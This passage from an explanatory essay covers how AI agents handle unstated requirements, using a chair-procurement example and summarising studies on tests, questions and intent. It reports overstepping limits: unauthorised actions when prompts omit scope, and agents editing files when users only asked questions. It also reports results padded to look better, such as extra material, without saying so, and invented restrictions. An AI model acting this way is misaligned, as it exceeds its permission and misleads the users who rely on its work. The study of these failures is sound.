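The user mentioned neither tax nor stock, so the checklist has no item for either, and even perfect tracing can't find a requirement the request doesn't state. Splitting the job makes the tax problem harder to notice, because the subagent for A has no information about how the other two suppliers quote.

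A strict list can make this worse. A rule that every item must quote the user would delete "all prices share a tax basis", unless the writer tied it to the word "compare", which would be a fair reading. It would also delete an item about stock, because nothing in the message supports one. The agents also stop looking and deliver the result once every hard requirement is met, while someone reading the comparison without a list might have asked about VAT.

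### Passing the tests without being fit to use

Software shows how large the gap can be, because projects have both automatic tests and people who decide whether to accept a change. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR reviewed 15 results by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes.

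| Problem | 11 results that failed the tests | 4 results that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing results had about as many problems as failing ones. Four results is a very small sample, but it fits the chair example, where seven ticks give no information about VAT. METR estimated that fixing a passing result would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

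In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

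Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests also missed failures to do what the issue asked. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of meeting the standards. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may differ for models from late 2026.

### Where an unstated requirement can be found

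It helps to sort implicit requirements by where an agent could find them, because that determines whether it should infer, inspect or ask.

| Where to find it | Example for the chairs | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Prices share a tax basis | Inference |
| Files or project at hand | Company rules allow only approved suppliers | Inspection |
| Earlier conversation | The user said last week that the office opens on 1 March | Inspection of the history |
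| Consequences of an action | A "get a quote" button sends the supplier a message | Inference and inspection, before acting |
| Preferences only the user knows | Whether the €50,000 includes VAT | A question |

One need can involve several of these. Common practice suggests that a buyer wants chairs that are available, and the suppliers' websites may show what is in stock, but only the user knows how long they can wait.

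Models are fairly good at following common practice that a prompt doesn't mention, but they aren't reliable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. The tax basis is a requirement of this kind, since it matters only when suppliers' quotes treat tax differently.

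These guesses also change when a company updates its model. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write skimmable text unprompted. Across all the updates studied, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. So a requirement that agents usually meet without being told still needs to be checked. The models in this study are old, and newer ones probably guess more of these requirements, but their guesses may still change between versions.

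Agents often miss unstated requirements that they could find in the files or project at hand because they don't look. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods is easy, but the phone plays different sound channels in each ear, and the balance is far to one side. The agent has to find and correct both settings, then restart the podcast, because changing the first setting pauses it.

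The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the criteria on average. In 156 partly successful runs, the common mistakes were all failures to inspect: acting without exploring, turning on a feature without the settings it depended on, and changing a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% is not an estimate of how often agents meet unstated needs in ordinary work. The agents also couldn't ask questions, so the test doesn't cover requirements that only a user could supply.

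Needs from an earlier conversation should be the easiest to recover if the agent still has the conversation. A subagent usually doesn't, so the orchestrator has to pass on the opening date. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between needs that a model can infer from one remark and needs that it can infer only by combining several. Its 198 dialogues also test whether a model offers a useful next step after finishing a task. This was difficult for the 16 models tested, and their scores on six standard benchmarks were poor predictors of how well they did it.

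Consequences matter most when an action can't be undone. A request to delete old documents to free up space surely doesn't cover the only copy of a current project, so the agent should check for backups first. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) tested how well agents infer such limits, using pairs of harmless programming tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent could touch. With Claude Code, the share of runs with unauthorised actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when the prompt left this out. Qu selected tasks that could reveal such differences, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. The comparison still supports writing down any side constraint someone thinks of, however obvious it seems.

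### A second list for assumptions

Inferred requirements can go in a second list, with the reason for each item in place of the user's words. Adding them to R1–R7 would make it harder to tell what the user said.

| Assumption | Basis | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| I1: all prices share a tax basis | Common practice | Have each subagent report VAT, then convert |
| I2: the €50,000 excludes VAT | The user seems to represent a company, which can usually reclaim it | Ask, or give both figures |
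| I3: all 200 chairs are needed within two months | A guess, since the user gave no date | Report stock and delivery times |
| I4: the supplier must be on the approved list | The company's purchasing rules | Check the list |

The writer should read the project's rules before drafting this list, because quoting a document supports I4 much better than a guess does. The projects in METR's first study discussed their work in public and documented it well, so the agent could probably have learned many of their standards by reading. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might close some of the gap, but it didn't test this.

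A result should not fail only because it misses an item on the second list. Chen and colleagues found that mistaking preferences for mandatory requirements could make a request impossible to satisfy, and a wrong guess could do the same. If the user confirms I2, their reply supplies the missing quotation, and the item can move to the first list as R8.

*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that keeps such a list. Before it derives anything, the system must record its interpretation of the problem and the definitions and conventions it will use. Later steps cite the assumptions they depend on, so a researcher can follow the effects of each choice. A verifier also looks for assumptions missing from the list. The paper acknowledges that the system may still fail to detect a choice it has made, in which case nobody can examine that choice.

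Marking assumptions doesn't reveal which ones are wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, gave agents 50 engineering briefs, each describing the loads and supports for a part whose shape software would then optimise. In one version, OpenAI's Codex had to mark which values it had assumed. It misread eight briefs, and the marks flagged all eight, but they also flagged most of the correct specifications, so fewer than 30% of the flagged specifications were wrong. It makes sense to put the assumptions that could change the result at the top, so that I2 doesn't get lost among layout choices.

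The full list of requirements should go to the checker but not into every brief. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them. A program that chose which requirements to state improved the results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, mostly because models already met many requirements by default.

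The orchestrator can show the user both lists before the work starts. I3 may remind them of the opening date, which they might not have thought of if they had checked only their own words. But some assumptions arise later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that use a web browser, notes that many arise at points nobody can predict during planning. The researchers showed participants a list of the agent's assumptions and marked whether the agent had found evidence against a requirement or too little information. For the chairs, the agents should add new assumptions to the list as they work and show it again with the result.

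### When a question is worth asking

When only the user knows a preference, the agent has to guess or ask. *Tell Me More!* (2024), which predates the current systems, presented a set of vague tasks with the missing details marked, and a model trained to ask for them.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details such as error messages. A second model played the user, answering from the full description and saying so when it didn't contain the answer. Requiring the agents to ask questions raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

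When not instructed to ask questions, the models nearly always went ahead without asking. Even when encouraged to ask, most of them struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) did this well.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. In a similar experiment, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that removing details lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The rate was 36.8% when GPT-5 wrote the questions, with an average of 5.1 per problem. A small model trained to ask useful questions matched that rate with an average of 3.0. The paper also found that users can more easily answer questions about what they observed than about a program's internal state. Similarly, a chair buyer can say when the office opens but may not know which durability standard the chairs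 should meet.

Yang and Wang's engineering briefs show the trade-off with a more recent agent. "Right" below includes correctly refusing an impossible brief.

| What Codex could do | Right, of 50 | Wrong but delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Questions about anything | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Questions only about marked assumptions | 47 | 3 | 6 |

All six wrong specifications in the first row passed the system's automatic rules, and five came from guessing a missing fact. One of these guesses made the part more than two and a half times as flexible as intended. When Codex could ask freely, 45 of its 59 questions concerned briefs that already stated everything. Limiting its questions eliminated those about complete briefs but left three errors. Claude Code, with the same freedom to ask, asked only seven questions and got 46 briefs right.

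A program supplied the answers from stored facts, so 50 out of 50 is an upper limit. In both software experiments, too, the simulated user answered at once and never got annoyed. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long jobs with missing details, lists interruption, delay and loss of trust as the costs of a question, and recommends asking when the expected value of the answer exceeds them. Including the chance that the user can answer gives a rough rule:

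> ask if: chance of a wrong guess × chance the user can answer × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agents guess the delivery date wrongly, a 90% chance that the user knows it, and redoing the comparison would take two hours. Asking the user would then save about 32 minutes on average, far more than the five minutes the interruption might take. If the agents are instead unsure whether to list the suppliers alphabetically, a wrong guess might take one minute to fix, so they should just choose. These numbers are guesses, but even rough estimates are enough to tell the two cases apart.

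### Requirements and work that nobody wanted

An agent that looks for unstated needs will sometimes invent them. Besides the five wrong guesses, Codex mistakenly added solid supports to a part whose brief was complete. Such additions can make a result look better. Three of the wrong specifications used 3–10% more material than intended, so the parts appeared slightly stiffer. A chair agent could likewise make the comparison look stronger by choosing a better chair and using up the budget without saying so. An agent can also add restrictions that nobody imposed, as with Chu's invented approval rules.

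Recent models sometimes treat a question as a request for work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had handled errors a certain way, and Kimi K3 changed three files and added something else the user hadn't requested.

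These counts include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documents. After weighting the sample, Lim and Neo estimate that a person would agree with 55% of the positive verdicts. They defend the stricter count because their definition covered any file. For a user who wanted only an answer, a changed program could be a more serious problem than an edited comment.

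### The letter or the intention

One position is that agents should do what the request says and report their doubts. The user can then see what they got, and a checker can compare the result with the request's fixed wording. An agent that acts on a guess about the user's intention might be wrong, and its guess might change with the next model update. Lim and Neo's results support this caution, since an agent can easily mistake a plain question for an invitation to edit.

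The other position is that people rely on shared context and don't want to spell everything out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that a technically correct result can be useless or harmful if it violates an unstated requirement, and that many agents work in the background, where questions are unwelcome. *AURA* (2026) tested 100 queries written to hide what the user needed, such as asking where someone is in order to find out whether they are free. Literal answers scored 0.223 out of 1 for covering the hidden need. An agent that could look things up scored 0.733, and adding a step to infer the intention raised this to 0.804, so most of the improvement came before the inference step was added. The queries deliberately favour inference, and the scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

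The two positions differ more over acting on what the agent infers than over looking things up. Checking the VAT and the stock takes little effort, stays within the request, and does no harm if the user doesn't care. The same is true of an inferred restraint, such as checking for backups before deleting a file, as long as the agent doesn't stop to ask each time. In these cases it makes sense for the agent to follow the user's likely intention.

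The literal wording of the request should prevail when an inference would relax a stated limit or give the agent a new permission. The user may well want the best price, but that doesn't entitle a subagent to email supplier B for a discount. Similarly, if the user set a two-page limit, the orchestrator shouldn't deliver three pages because it thinks the user would find them more useful. It can deliver two and offer the third.

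The €50,000 limit is harder because the words allow both readings. If the user is a company that can reclaim VAT, the lower prices are probably the relevant ones, but a school or hospital often can't reclaim it. One question would settle this. If the user is away, the agents can give both figures and make the recommendation depend on the answer:

> Without VAT, all three suppliers are under €50,000, and I recommend B at €42,417 including delivery. With VAT, B costs €50,900 and no supplier is under the limit. Could you check which figure applies to you before ordering? I also looked at stock. B has all 200 chairs, while A has only 80 and needs five months for the rest.
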